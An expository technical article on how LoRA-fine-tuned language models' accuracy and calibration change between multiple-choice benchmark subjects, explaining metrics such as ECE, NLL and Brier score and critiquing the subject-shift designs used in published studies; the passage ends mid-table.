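# How fine-tuned language models generalise across benchmark subjects, and how well their uncertainty holds up

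## Fine-tuning, multiple-choice benchmarks and calibration

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, which produces the base model. Fine-tuning is further training of the base model on a small set of examples of one task, here a few hundred or a few thousand multiple-choice questions. It usually makes the model more accurate at the task, but it also changes the probabilities the model gives its answers, and these often don't match how frequently the answers are right. For example, a fine-tuned model may give 90% probability to answers that are right only 70% of the time.

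To test how far a fine-tuned model's accuracy and calibration carry over to other subjects, researchers train it on questions about one subject, then test it on new questions about that subject (the in-domain split) and on questions about a different one (the shifted split). Accuracy is usually lower on the shifted split. This is a problem mainly when the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its chosen answer, falls by less than its accuracy. If both fall by the same amount, the harm is limited because users can see which answers to distrust.

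In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this experiment on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba. After training on elementary science questions, the model got 69.5% of held-out questions from the same benchmark right. On physics questions from another benchmark it got 27.2%, where blind guessing among four options would give 25%. The average gap between its confidence and accuracy was 21 percentage points on the science questions and 38 on the physics questions, where it was far too confident. This doesn't prove that fine-tuning made the model worse at physics, since a model this small may have been close to guessing on those questions before training.

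### From letter scores to probabilities

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) ended each prompt with "Answer:" and took whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D had the highest probability as the model's answer. The model did not write out an explanation or any intermediate steps.

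Take a question from one of the benchmarks below, which asks what the sun is responsible for. The options are puppies learning new tricks (A), children growing old (B), flowers wilting in a vase (C) and plants sprouting and blooming (D). Suppose a model produces these scores (the numbers are invented):

| Option | Score s | e^s | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.02 |
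| C | 3.0 | 20.1 | 0.25 |
| D | 4.0 | 54.6 | 0.69 |

Each probability is e^s divided by the sum of the third column, 79.1. The model answers D, correctly, with a confidence of 0.69.

The calculation leaves out the rest of the vocabulary. In the full list of next tokens, D might have a probability of only 0.55, with 0.80 for the four letters together and the remaining 0.20 spread over words such as "The". Dividing 0.55 by 0.80 gives 0.69 again. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, write this normalisation as

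$$p_T(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y' \in T} p(y' \mid x)}$$

where x is the prompt, y is an answer and T is the set of allowed letters. The division hides something. A model that puts 5% of its total probability on the four letters, because it was about to begin a sentence, can end up with the same four numbers as a model that puts 95% there.

### Fine-tuning with LoRA

During fine-tuning, a training program feeds the model a question, looks up the probability the model gives the correct letter, and adjusts the weights (the numbers inside the network) to raise that probability. Formally, the program minimises the sum of −log p(y | x) over the training questions, where x is the question and y is the correct letter. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's Llama 2 this way in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, using the model's scores for A, B, C and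 D.

Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory. Most of the experiments in this field use a cheaper method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced under the name low-rank adaptation. A language model consists largely of weight matrices, each of which turns an input vector x into an output vector h. LoRA freezes the original matrix W and adds the product of two small trainable matrices, B and A:

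$$h = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BAx$$

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k. The rank r is small, often 8, and the fixed constant α sets the size of the correction. B and A together are called an adapter. At the start of training, A holds random numbers and B holds zeros, so BA is zero and the model behaves exactly like the base model. Any later difference between the two models comes from the training questions and the randomness of the training run.

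If d = k = 4,096, a width that Yang and colleagues give for Llama 2's attention layers, W holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. A rank-8 adapter for W holds 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 1/256 as many. Wang and colleagues attached rank-8 adapters to two kinds of matrix in every attention layer of LLaMA-13b, a 13-billion-parameter model. Together, the adapters had about 6 million trainable numbers and took up 30 megabytes, compared with 25 gigabytes for the model.

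An adapter's six million trainable parameters are few compared with the model's 13 billion, but they still amount to more than a thousand for every question in a typical training set. The adapter therefore has ample capacity to overfit its training questions.

Ordinary LoRA training is point-estimate fine-tuning, which means it produces a single set of adapter weights. Papers label it MLE (maximum likelihood estimation), or MAP (maximum a posteriori) when the training includes weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero.

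### The benchmarks

Studies usually take their subjects from MMLU, a benchmark by Hendrycks and colleagues. Students collected its 15,908 four-option questions from free online material such as practice exams, and the authors sorted them into 57 subjects in four groups.

| Group | Subjects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| STEM | 19 | college physics, abstract algebra, anatomy, machine learning |
| Humanities | 13 | professional law, philosophy, formal logic, prehistory |
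| Social sciences | 12 | sociology, econometrics, US foreign policy |
| Other | 13 | professional medicine, nutrition, marketing, global facts |

Some closely related subjects fall in different categories. Anatomy counts as STEM, while college medicine and clinical knowledge count as Other, so the training data for a model trained on STEM and tested on Other already includes material close to medicine.

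Each MMLU subject has three parts. The development part holds five questions, which experimenters can place in the prompt as worked examples. The validation part has 1,540 questions across all subjects and is used for choosing settings. The test part has 14,079 questions, with at least 100 per subject, and gives the final score. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out a large training part because they wanted to measure what models had learned from training on general text. Anyone who fine-tunes on MMLU therefore has to assemble a training set from the development and validation parts, which yields a few hundred questions per group.

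Subjects also vary widely in difficulty before any fine-tuning. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model in 2020, scored 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry. A fine-tuned model's drop in accuracy from one subject to another may therefore reflect only the base model's uneven knowledge. Ruling that out requires testing the base model on the same two subjects.

Three other benchmarks recur as training sets or as shifted splits:

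- OpenBookQA, which *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (2018) introduced, has 5,957 questions built around 1,326 elementary science facts, and a typical question needs one of those facts plus some everyday knowledge, such as that armour is made of metal.
- ARC, from Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, has 7,787 school science questions in an Easy and a Challenge set, the latter holding only questions that two simple algorithms, one based on retrieval and one on word co-occurrence, both got wrong.
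- CommonsenseQA covers everyday knowledge, such as where one would go to find people, and offers five options instead of four.

### What can shift

Each example is a pair (x, y), where x is a question with its options and y is the correct letter. Distribution shift means that the test pairs come from a different probability distribution than the training pairs. The two distributions can differ in the questions, in how often each letter is correct, or in the relation between questions and answers.

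Changing the subject mainly changes the questions. Physics problems replace questions about sprouting plants, but the rule for what counts as correct stays the same. The wording can also change within the same subject. For example, Samplawski and colleagues trained models on logic puzzles drawn as circuits and tested them on equivalent puzzles written as formulas.

The distribution of correct letters shifts if, for example, C is correct more often in the test set than in training. A model that has learned a slight preference for B will then lose accuracy for a reason unrelated to the subject. Moving from CommonsenseQA to MMLU also removes the fifth answer option, E.

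The relation between questions and answers shifts when a question's correct answer changes, as happens to a tax question after a change in the law. Corrections to an answer key have the same effect. Samplawski and colleagues took their MMLU questions from MMLU-Redux 2.0, which fixes known faults in the original, so their scores are not strictly comparable with older MMLU scores.

Real subject splits mix these changes, and the amount of shift varies widely, so testing on a different benchmark is only weak evidence of a large shift. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on OpenBookQA in 2023, it scored 78.7% on that benchmark and 77.7% on ARC-Easy, with almost the same gap between confidence and accuracy on both. On MMLU's law questions it scored 37.4%, and the gap more than doubled.

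### Measuring accuracy and calibration

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the most probable letter is the correct one. For N questions, with ŷ for the model's choice and the indicator **1** equal to one when its condition holds and zero otherwise,

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(\hat{y}_n = y_n)$$

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3 was not calibrated, and that its average confidence on a subject differed from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points. When asked how many chromosomes human body cells contain, it chose 23, the number of pairs, with 97.5% confidence, although the correct answer is 46.

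The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The experimenter sorts the answers into K groups, called bins, by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_k) - \text{conf}(B_k)\bigr|$$

Here |B_k| is the number of answers in bin k. Samplawski and colleagues follow earlier work in using 15 bins. Two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a model gives ten answers with these confidences:

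| Bin | Right answers | Wrong answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 0.38, 0.45 | 0.35, 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 and above | 0.85, 0.92, 0.98 | 0.80, 0.89, 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The first bin holds four of the ten answers and the second holds six, so ECE = 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.28. With a single bin, ECE would be 0.20, the gap between the average confidence of 0.70 and the accuracy of 0.50. It would be lower because the model's underconfidence in the first bin would partly cancel its overconfidence in the second.

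ECE can never be smaller than that overall gap, so average confidence can be no higher than accuracy plus ECE. For the Qwen3 figures at the start of this section, that limit is 0.90 on the in-domain split (0.695 + 0.209) and 0.65 on physics (0.272 + 0.379). If the model was overconfident in every bin, these limits are its actual average confidence, which fell by about 25 points from the in-domain split to physics while accuracy fell by 42.

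A low ECE does not make a model useful. As Yang and colleagues point out, a model that answers at random, with confidence to match, has an ECE of zero. The measure also tends to run too high on small test sets. For these reasons papers report it next to scores that depend on the probability of the correct answer. The first of these is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(y_n \mid x_n)$$

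In the sun example, the correct letter had a probability of 0.69, which contributes 0.37 to the average. If C had been correct, the contribution would have been 1.37. In GPT-3's chromosome answer, the correct option had a probability of at most 0.025, which contributes at least 3.69. Because a contribution has no upper limit, a few confident mistakes can dominate the average.

A model that assigns 25% probability to each of the four answer letters has a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 1.39. The fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B did barely better on its in-domain split, with an NLL of 1.21, although it got more than two thirds of the questions right. On physics its NLL was 1.98, which is worse than assigning equal probabilities.

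The Brier score adds up the squared errors over all C options, where t is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\bigl(p(c \mid x_n) - t_{n,c}\bigr)^2$$

The Brier score runs from 0 to 2, so no single mistake can dominate the average. The sun answer scores 0.16, and would score 1.04 if C were correct. Equal probabilities on four options score 0.75. Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.49 in-domain and 0.94 on physics, so the conclusion about physics does not depend on NLL's heavy penalty for confident errors.

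AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. Given two groups of items and a score s for each, it is the chance that a random member of the first group, P, scores higher than a random member of the second, Q:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|P|\,|Q|}\sum_{i \in P}\sum_{j \in Q}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}(s_i > s_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(s_i = s_j)\Bigr)$$

An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. In the ten-answer table, let P be the right answers, Q the wrong ones, and confidence the score. The right answer has the higher confidence in 15 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.60. Halving every confidence would change the ECE but not the AUROC, because the order would stay the same. Wang and colleagues instead use AUROC to measure how well low confidence identifies questions from unfamiliar subjects, where P is the questions from the shifted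 split and Q is those from the in-domain split.

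## How training and test subjects are chosen

Most published subject-split experiments use one of three designs. Researchers train and test on different subject groups within MMLU, train on CommonsenseQA's everyday questions and test on MMLU, or train on OpenBookQA's elementary science questions and test on ARC and MMLU. In all three designs, more than the subject changes between training and test, so it is hard to tell why a model does worse.

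### Splitting MMLU by subject group

Wang and colleagues used two of MMLU's four subject groups, social sciences and STEM. They combined the development and validation questions into training sets of 397 questions for social sciences and 411 for STEM. The test sets have 3,077 and 3,018 questions, respectively. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-13b on each group separately and tested each fine-tuned model on both.

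Running the experiment both ways helps to separate the effect of the training from the unequal difficulty of the subjects. Even after training on the matching group, Wang and colleagues' models got about 60% of the social science questions right and only 41% of the STEM questions. Write A(T → E) for accuracy on test group E after training on group T. The obvious measure of the loss is

$$A(\text{social} \to \text{social}) - A(\text{social} \to \text{STEM})$$

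but this mixes the difference in difficulty with the effect of training on the wrong subject. A better measure is

$$A(\text{STEM} \to \text{STEM}) - A(\text{social} \to \text{STEM})$$

Here both models answer the same questions, so the difficulty of STEM largely cancels out.

*Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (Balabanov and Linander, 2024) reuses the design with Mistral-7b, a 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. Its social science sets are the same size as Wang and colleagues', but its STEM sets are larger, with 430 training and 3,153 test questions. "MMLU STEM" probably differs between the two papers because of anatomy, since the 19 extra training questions and 135 extra test questions match the number of anatomy questions in MMLU. The MMLU paper lists anatomy under STEM, but the code released with it files anatomy under health, so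 Wang and colleagues probably followed the code.

Either way, the training sets are small, with an average of 20 to 35 questions for each subject in a group. That is enough to show a model what the questions look like, but not to teach it much physics or sociology. Balabanov and Linander suspect that their models overfitted the MMLU training questions before learning anything that carried over to new ones.

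### From CommonsenseQA to MMLU

Both teams also trained on CommonsenseQA and tested on MMLU. The standard CommonsenseQA training set has 9,741 questions (Wang and colleagues list 8,741, apparently a misprint). One asks where a revolving door also serves as a security measure, and the answer is a bank. By contrast, an MMLU STEM question from university algebra asks for which values of c a certain quotient of a polynomial ring is a field.

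MMLU questions can also be much longer than CommonsenseQA questions, so Balabanov and Linander set a limit of 512 tokens for an MMLU prompt and 128 for a CommonsenseQA prompt. They recorded six probabilities for every question, one for each of the letters a to e and one for all other tokens together. MMLU questions have only four options, so any probability a model gives to e goes to an answer that cannot be correct.

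CommonsenseQA also supplies about 24 times as many training questions as the social science part of MMLU. If a model trained on CommonsenseQA behaves differently on STEM from one trained on social sciences, the reason could be the subject, the fifth answer option or the extra 9,300 questions.

### From OpenBookQA to ARC and MMLU

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on OpenBookQA in 2023 and sorted their shifted splits into two groups. The "smaller" shift was to ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, on the grounds that these also contain commonsense multiple-choice questions like those in OpenBookQA. The "larger" shift was to four MMLU subjects, which the authors assembled from 15 of MMLU's 57 tasks:

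| Label | MMLU tasks | Questions in MMLU's test files |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | college computer science, computer security, high school computer science, machine learning | 412 |
| Engineering | electrical engineering | 145 |
| Law | international law, jurisprudence, professional law | 1,763 |
| Health | anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine, human aging, nutrition, professional medicine, virology | 1,540 |

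The subject labels are broader than the questions they cover. Engineering is a single task and has no questions on bridges, engines or chemical plants. Law has three tasks, but 1,534 of its 1,763 questions are from professional law, so the law score mostly reflects that task if every question counts equally.

The four scores also differ in precision. The standard error of an accuracy a on N questions, which is the typical error from having drawn these questions and not others, is

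$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{N}}$$

This comes to about 4 percentage points for engineering, where the fine-tuned model scored 41.2%, and about 1 point for law, where it scored 37.4%. Engineering's apparent lead over law could therefore be due to chance.

### How the OpenBookQA design became standard

Yang and colleagues introduced the design to test a Bayesian method, which uses a range of plausible adapter weights instead of a single set. Researchers who later worked on such methods needed to compare their results with Yang's, so they used the same tests. In 2026, Samplawski and colleagues described the wider protocol, including its training sets and calibration measures, as the standard in essentially all later work on the problem.

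*Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) switched to the newer Llama 3.1 8B. It kept OpenBookQA for training and the two ARC sets as the "small shift", but its "large shift" consisted of only two MMLU subjects, college chemistry and college physics. This reduced the large-shift test from nearly 3,900 questions to about 200, so the results are noisy. For one version of the method, accuracy on chemistry averaged 39.7%, with a spread of 7.3 points between training runs.

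Samplawski and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of several sizes on five MMLU subjects: biology, computer science, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They took the questions from the corrected MMLU-Redux 2.0. Law and health were no longer included, so every subject was a science or closely related to one. They included the experiment mainly for comparison with earlier papers. They call it a poor test of how models perform on unfamiliar data, because scores on these benchmarks depend heavily on the base model's prior knowledge.

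### What changes besides the subject

| | Social sciences and STEM, either way | CommonsenseQA to MMLU | OpenBookQA to ARC | OpenBookQA to MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | society to science, or the reverse | everyday life to academic subjects | elementary science to school science, with much overlap | elementary science to computing, engineering, law and health (2023) or college chemistry and physics (2024) |
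| Difficulty | STEM is harder | mostly harder | similar for Easy, harder for Challenge | much harder |
| School level | mixed on both sides | none, to anything up to professional exams | elementary, to a wider range of school years | elementary, to high school, college and professional |
| Source | same benchmark | crowd workers' questions, to practice exams and similar material | crowd workers' questions, to real school tests | crowd workers' questions, to practice exams and similar material |
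| Wording | more formulas in STEM | short everyday sentences, to longer technical ones | similar | short sentences, to longer technical ones |
| Options | 4 and 4 | 5 to 4 | 4 to 4 | 4 to 4 |
| Calculation | much more common in STEM | none, to frequent in STEM | uncommon in both | uncommon, to frequent in chemistry and physics, rare in law |

Only the split within MMLU keeps both the source and the number of options fixed, though difficulty and calculation still change with the topic. Moving from CommonsenseQA to MMLU changes every row.

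Replacing law and health with chemistry and physics shows how much the choice of subjects matters. College physics is closer in topic to elementary science than contract law is, but it also needs much more calculation, which is hard for a model that has to give an answer letter immediately, without working. A model could therefore do badly on physics because of the arithmetic and on law because it doesn't know the law, and papers would attribute both results to a "large" shift.

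A cleaner experiment would change one factor at a time, rather than topic and answer format together. Researchers could, for example, train on high school physics and test on high school chemistry, matching the questions for length and for whether they need calculation. MMLU has few training questions per subject, so they would have to write or collect more.

### How large is a large shift?

"Small" and "large" are the researchers' judgements. Yang and colleagues based theirs on how similar the questions are. Shi and colleagues wrote that the lower performance on chemistry and physics was expected because of the "significant domain difference". That may well be true, but it explains little without a separate measurement of the difference, since the drop in performance is the main sign that the difference is significant.

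Both papers contain the numbers for a partial check. As well as testing OpenBookQA models on ARC, the authors fine-tuned models on ARC directly. This allows the comparison recommended above, in which the test questions stay the same and only the training questions change. These are the accuracies for point-estimate fine-tuning with weight decay:

| Model | Test set | Trained on the same ARC set | Trained on OpenBookQA |
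|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | ARC-Challenge | 66.3% | 67.9% |
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | ARC-Easy | 84.7% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | ARC-Challenge | 81.1% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | ARC-Easy | 91.6% | 86.6% |

Training on OpenBookQA instead of ARC barely lowered scores on ARC-Challenge. With Llama 2 it raised them slightly, perhaps because OpenBookQA has more than four times as many training questions as ARC-Challenge. On ARC-Easy, it lowered scores by 5 to 7 points.

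Studies usually compare a model's accuracy on a new benchmark with its accuracy on the one it was trained on, which can make harder questions look like a bigger shift. After training on OpenBookQA, Llama 2 scored 11 points lower on ARC-Challenge than on OpenBookQA, and 1 point lower on ARC-Easy. The drop on ARC-Challenge reflects its harder questions, since a model trained on them did no better.

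The same check is impossible for law or college physics, because neither paper includes a model trained on those subjects. The base model is also missing from both tables of shifted results, so it's unclear how much the shift contributes to the low MMLU scores, if at all.

There are ways to measure the difference between two sets of questions directly. A common one is to train a simple classifier to tell which set a question comes from. If it makes errors on a fraction ε of new questions, the distance is

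$$d = 2(1 - 2\varepsilon)$$

When the two sets are indistinguishable, the classifier can only guess, so ε is 0.5 and d is 0. When it can always tell them apart, d is 2. None of the papers here reports such a figure. It would be useful but would not establish much on its own, because a classifier might separate CommonsenseQA from MMLU perfectly just by looking for a fifth option.

A single distance would also fail to show that transfer can work in only one direction, because the distance between two sets is the same both ways. In Samplawski and colleagues' experiment with logic puzzles, models trained on circuits did well on formulas, but models trained on formulas did not do well on circuits.

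Shifts with a known size are easier to study than shifts between school subjects, which have no numerical scale. In another experiment, Samplawski and colleagues added random noise to medical images, repeatedly doubling its strength from 1 to 128 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, and recorded how accuracy fell.

### Out of distribution for which training?

These papers describe their shifted splits as "out of distribution", a term from the study of models with a single training set. For an image classifier trained only on photographs of animals, a photograph of a lorry is outside all of its training data. A language model, however, is trained in two rounds. A law question is outside the science questions used for fine-tuning, but the base model was already trained on an enormous quantity of text, which almost certainly included textbooks, court decisions and legal advice.

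Balabanov and Linander build this into their mathematics. They treat the pretrained weights as the model's starting belief, and add a penalty to the training objective for moving away from them:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \lVert B^{(i)}A^{(i)} \rVert^2$$

The sum runs over all the adapters. If λ is very large, the corrections BA stay close to zero and the model keeps answering as the base model did. If λ is very small, fine-tuning can override what the base model learned. A science-trained model's performance on law therefore depends on how well the base model performs on law and how much the adapters improve or worsen that performance. The subject of the fine-tuning questions influences only the adapters' effect.

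The label "in-domain" can be misleading. Balabanov and Linander fine-tuned five copies of Mistral-7b on STEM questions and measured how much the copies disagreed with one another, a common sign that data is unfamiliar. The copies disagreed more on new STEM questions than on social science questions or CommonsenseQA, so by this measure the in-domain questions were the less familiar ones. Balabanov and Linander think that STEM is inherently harder for the model and that it retained knowledge of the other subjects from pretraining.

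For these reasons, "outside the fine-tuning distribution" is a more accurate description of such splits. It does not imply that the subjects are new to the model, and MMLU subjects rarely are.

### Questions the model may have seen

The base model may have been trained on the test questions themselves, not just on their subjects. Researchers call this contamination, and it is likely for these benchmarks because much of MMLU came from free web pages, and all the benchmarks in this section were online with their answers by the end of 2020, before training began on any of the Llama, Mistral or Qwen3 models.

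Samplawski and colleagues report that a Qwen3 model answered 91.2% of ARC-Challenge questions correctly without fine-tuning. They name direct or indirect exposure to the benchmark during pretraining as one possible cause. But a model that had learned school science from other texts would also score highly, so accuracy alone can't show whether the model was exposed to the benchmark.

Contamination can distort the comparison between splits in either direction. Suppose that a model has memorised a share m of the test questions, always gets those right, and has accuracy a on the rest. Its measured accuracy is

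$$m + (1-m)\,a$$

In an invented example, a model's accuracy on unseen questions is 70% in-domain and 50% on the shifted split, a true gap of 20 points. If it has memorised 30% of the in-domain questions and 10% of the shifted ones, it scores 79% and 55%, and the measured gap is 24 points. With the shares reversed, it scores 73% and 65%, and the measured gap is 8 points. Memorised answers also affect calibration. They are correct and given with high confidence, so they can hide overconfidence on the other questions.

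The most reliable remedy is to use questions that didn't exist when the base model was trained. Samplawski and colleagues generate some by computer. In one of their tasks, the program draws the graph of a random formula, and the model must pick the formula from four options. The supply of such questions is practically unlimited, and overlap with the pretraining text is unlikely. But these puzzles test reasoning and perception, so they can't show how a model fine-tuned on science performs on law, and fresh exam questions on law are expensive to write.

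### Errors in MMLU

In some MMLU questions, the official answer is wrong, more than one option is correct, or the question makes no sense without a missing figure or passage. Gema and colleagues built MMLU-Redux by re-examining 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2025), they estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU questions contain an error. The errors are spread very unevenly across subjects. In virology, they found problems in 57% of the questions they checked.

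Virology is one of the seven tasks in Yang and colleagues' health category and accounts for 166 of its 1,540 questions. If the same error rate applies to all 166, faulty virology questions make up about 6% of the category. A comparison between health and law could partly reflect differences in the quality of their answer keys.

Wrong answer keys also make a good model look overconfident. If a model answers every question correctly with 99% confidence but 5% of the official answers are wrong, it scores 95% and appears overconfident by 4 points. Label errors matter more as models improve, because a model that is close to guessing is about as likely to match a wrong key as a right one, so its measured accuracy changes little.

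MMLU-Redux 2.0 removes many of these problems but is much smaller, with about 100 questions per subject. Qwen3-0.6B's physics score of 27.2% has a standard error of more than 4 points, so it is consistent with both pure guessing and a true accuracy of 35%.

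## Why fine-tuned models become overconfident, and more so on other subjects

Fine-tuning lowers a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct letter. This loss can get close to zero but never reaches it, so even after the model picks the right letter for every training question, training can lower the loss further by raising that letter's score relative to the others. This makes the model more confident without changing its answers. The extra confidence does no harm on the training questions, where its answers are right, but on new questions the model makes mistakes, often with the same high confidence.

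### How training pushes the scores apart

Suppose a model scores the four options of a question (2, 0, 0, 0). The softmax function turns these scores into a probability of 71% for the first option and about 10% for each of the others. Tripling the scores to (6, 0, 0, 0) raises the first option to 99%. The model still picks the same answer, so its accuracy doesn't change. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the question falls from 0.34 to 0.01 if the first option is correct, but rises from 2.3 to 6.0 if another option is. The increase from one wrong answer therefore cancels the decrease from about eleven correct ones.

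The slope of the loss L shows why training keeps going in this direction. For the score s of option k it is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k} = p_k - t_k$$

where p is the option's probability and t is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. When the correct option has a probability of 71%, the slope is −0.29, so raising its score lowers the loss. At 99% the slope is only −0.007, but it still has the same sign. Most of these studies also use Adam or a variant of it, a training rule that rescales slopes to a roughly constant size, so the weights can keep moving at a fair speed even when the slopes are tiny.

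To see what this does to new questions, suppose the winning score leads the other three by the same margin m on every question, and that the model gets a share a of the questions right. The average NLL is then

$$\text{NLL} = \log\left(1 + 3e^{-m}\right) + (1-a)\,m$$

| Share of answers right | m = 0 (25% confidence) | m = 2 (71%) | m = 6 (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, as on learned training questions | 1.39 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
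| 70%, as on an in-domain split | 1.39 | 0.94 | 1.81 |
| 40%, as on a hard shifted split | 1.39 | 1.54 | 3.61 |

In the second and third rows, the NLL is lowest at the margin where confidence equals accuracy, which is about 1.9 for the second row and 0.7 for the third. In the first row, a larger margin always lowers the NLL. Training uses only questions from the first row, so it pushes the margin above the best value for new questions, and even further above the best value for a harder subject.

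### Overconfidence on new questions of the same kind

If this account is right, overconfidence should be worst when a model repeats a small training set many times. Yang and colleagues' 2023 results for Llama 2 7B fit this prediction well. They trained a separate model on each of six benchmarks, with the same number of steps and four questions per step, so by step 5,000 each model had seen 20,000 questions, counting repeats. Besides the science benchmarks, the six include Winogrande, where the model picks which of two options fills a gap in a sentence, and BoolQ, which has yes/no questions about short passages.

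A raw expected calibration error (ECE) is hard to compare across these benchmarks. Confidence can't go above 100%, so a model with few errors has little room to be overconfident. Dividing by the error rate helps. If a model is overconfident in every bin, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, and

$$\text{average confidence in wrong answers} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{ECE}}{1-\text{accuracy}}$$

The two sides are equal if all the right answers have 100% confidence. If the right answers have less, the wrong answers must have more to produce the same overall average. The passes and the last column below are calculations from the published figures.

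| Training and test benchmark | Training questions | Passes through them | Accuracy | ECE | Minimum average confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 640 | 31 | 67.4% | 31.2 | 96% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 18 | 66.3% | 31.0 | 92% |
| ARC-Easy | 2,251 | 9 | 84.7% | 13.4 | 88% |
| Winogrande, medium | 2,558 | 8 | 73.4% | 23.0 | 86% |
| OpenBookQA | 4,957 | 4 | 78.7% | 16.1 | 76% |
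| BoolQ | 9,427 | 2 | 86.1% | 4.0 | 29% |

The values in the last column fall steadily as the number of passes falls. The BoolQ value isn't informative, because confidence on a two-option question is never below 50%. The table can't show whether the repetition or the small number of questions causes the overconfidence, because when the number of steps is fixed, training on fewer questions means repeating each one more often.

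MMLU's training sets are smaller still. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-13b on 411 STEM questions, making 20 passes through them. On new STEM questions, an ensemble of five adapters had an accuracy of 0.41, an ECE of 0.40 and an NLL of 4.04. On social science questions, its accuracy was 0.60, its ECE 0.28 and its NLL 2.72. An NLL of 4.04 corresponds to a typical probability of 1.8% for the correct letter, compared with 25% if all four letters were given equal probability. Averaging over the adapters usually improved calibration, so a single adapter would probably have done worse.

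None of this involved a new subject. A model can be badly overconfident on exactly the kind of question it trained on.

Wang and colleagues also tested LLaMA-13b without fine-tuning, giving it three worked examples in the prompt instead. On CommonsenseQA it made more mistakes than the fine-tuned model, but its confidence was well calibrated. This suggests that fine-tuning caused most of the overconfidence in that case.

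The timing also supports this explanation. Balabanov and Linander trained Mistral-7b with learning rates 10 to 40 times lower than Wang and colleagues used, so each step changed the weights much less. The loss on new questions still began to rise after a couple of passes through the training data, and ECE rose with it, while accuracy barely fell. They point out that this combination means the models were becoming more confident in wrong answers.

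More recent models show the same pattern. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared early and late stages of fine-tuning on SciQ, a benchmark of four-option science questions. Between the two stages, accuracy rose slightly and calibration got worse for both models. Llama3-8B's accuracy rose from 93.0% to 93.4% and its ECE from 2.8 to 6.3. Qwen3-8B-Base's accuracy rose from 95.3% to 96.7% and its ECE from 2.4 to 3.1.

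Samplawski and colleagues give the NLL before and after fine-tuning for several benchmarks, which shows when the trade is worth making:

| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | NLL before | NLL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic circuits | 38.7% | 84.2% | 2.01 | 0.29 |
| Matching formulas to graphs | 67.3% | 96.6% | 1.92 | 0.09 |
| Winogrande, small | 51.1% | 76.0% | 1.66 | 2.61 |
| MathVerse (maths with diagrams) | 50.2% | 51.3% | 1.75 | 4.76 |

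The first two benchmarks have 10,000 training questions each, and the models learned something that carried over to new questions. On MathVerse, which has 1,465 training questions, fine-tuning hardly improved accuracy but nearly tripled the NLL. On Winogrande, fine-tuning greatly improved accuracy but also raised the NLL.

The model was already overconfident on Winogrande before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning made this worse. It was close to guessing between two options at the start. Giving each option 50% would have scored an NLL of 0.69, but the model scored 1.66, which means it was giving confident wrong answers.

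### Larger models

Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters on OpenBookQA and found that larger models were more accurate and better calibrated. The difference can be large, as it is between the two smallest models. The table gives their point-estimate results, again with the minimum average confidence in wrong answers.

| Test set | Model | Accuracy | ECE | Minimum average confidence in wrong answers |
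|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | Qwen3-0.6B | 69.5% | 20.9 | 69% |
| OpenBookQA | Qwen3-1.7B | 81.9% | 10.5 | 58% |
| ARC-Easy | Qwen3-0.6B | 80.7% | 16.8 | 87% |
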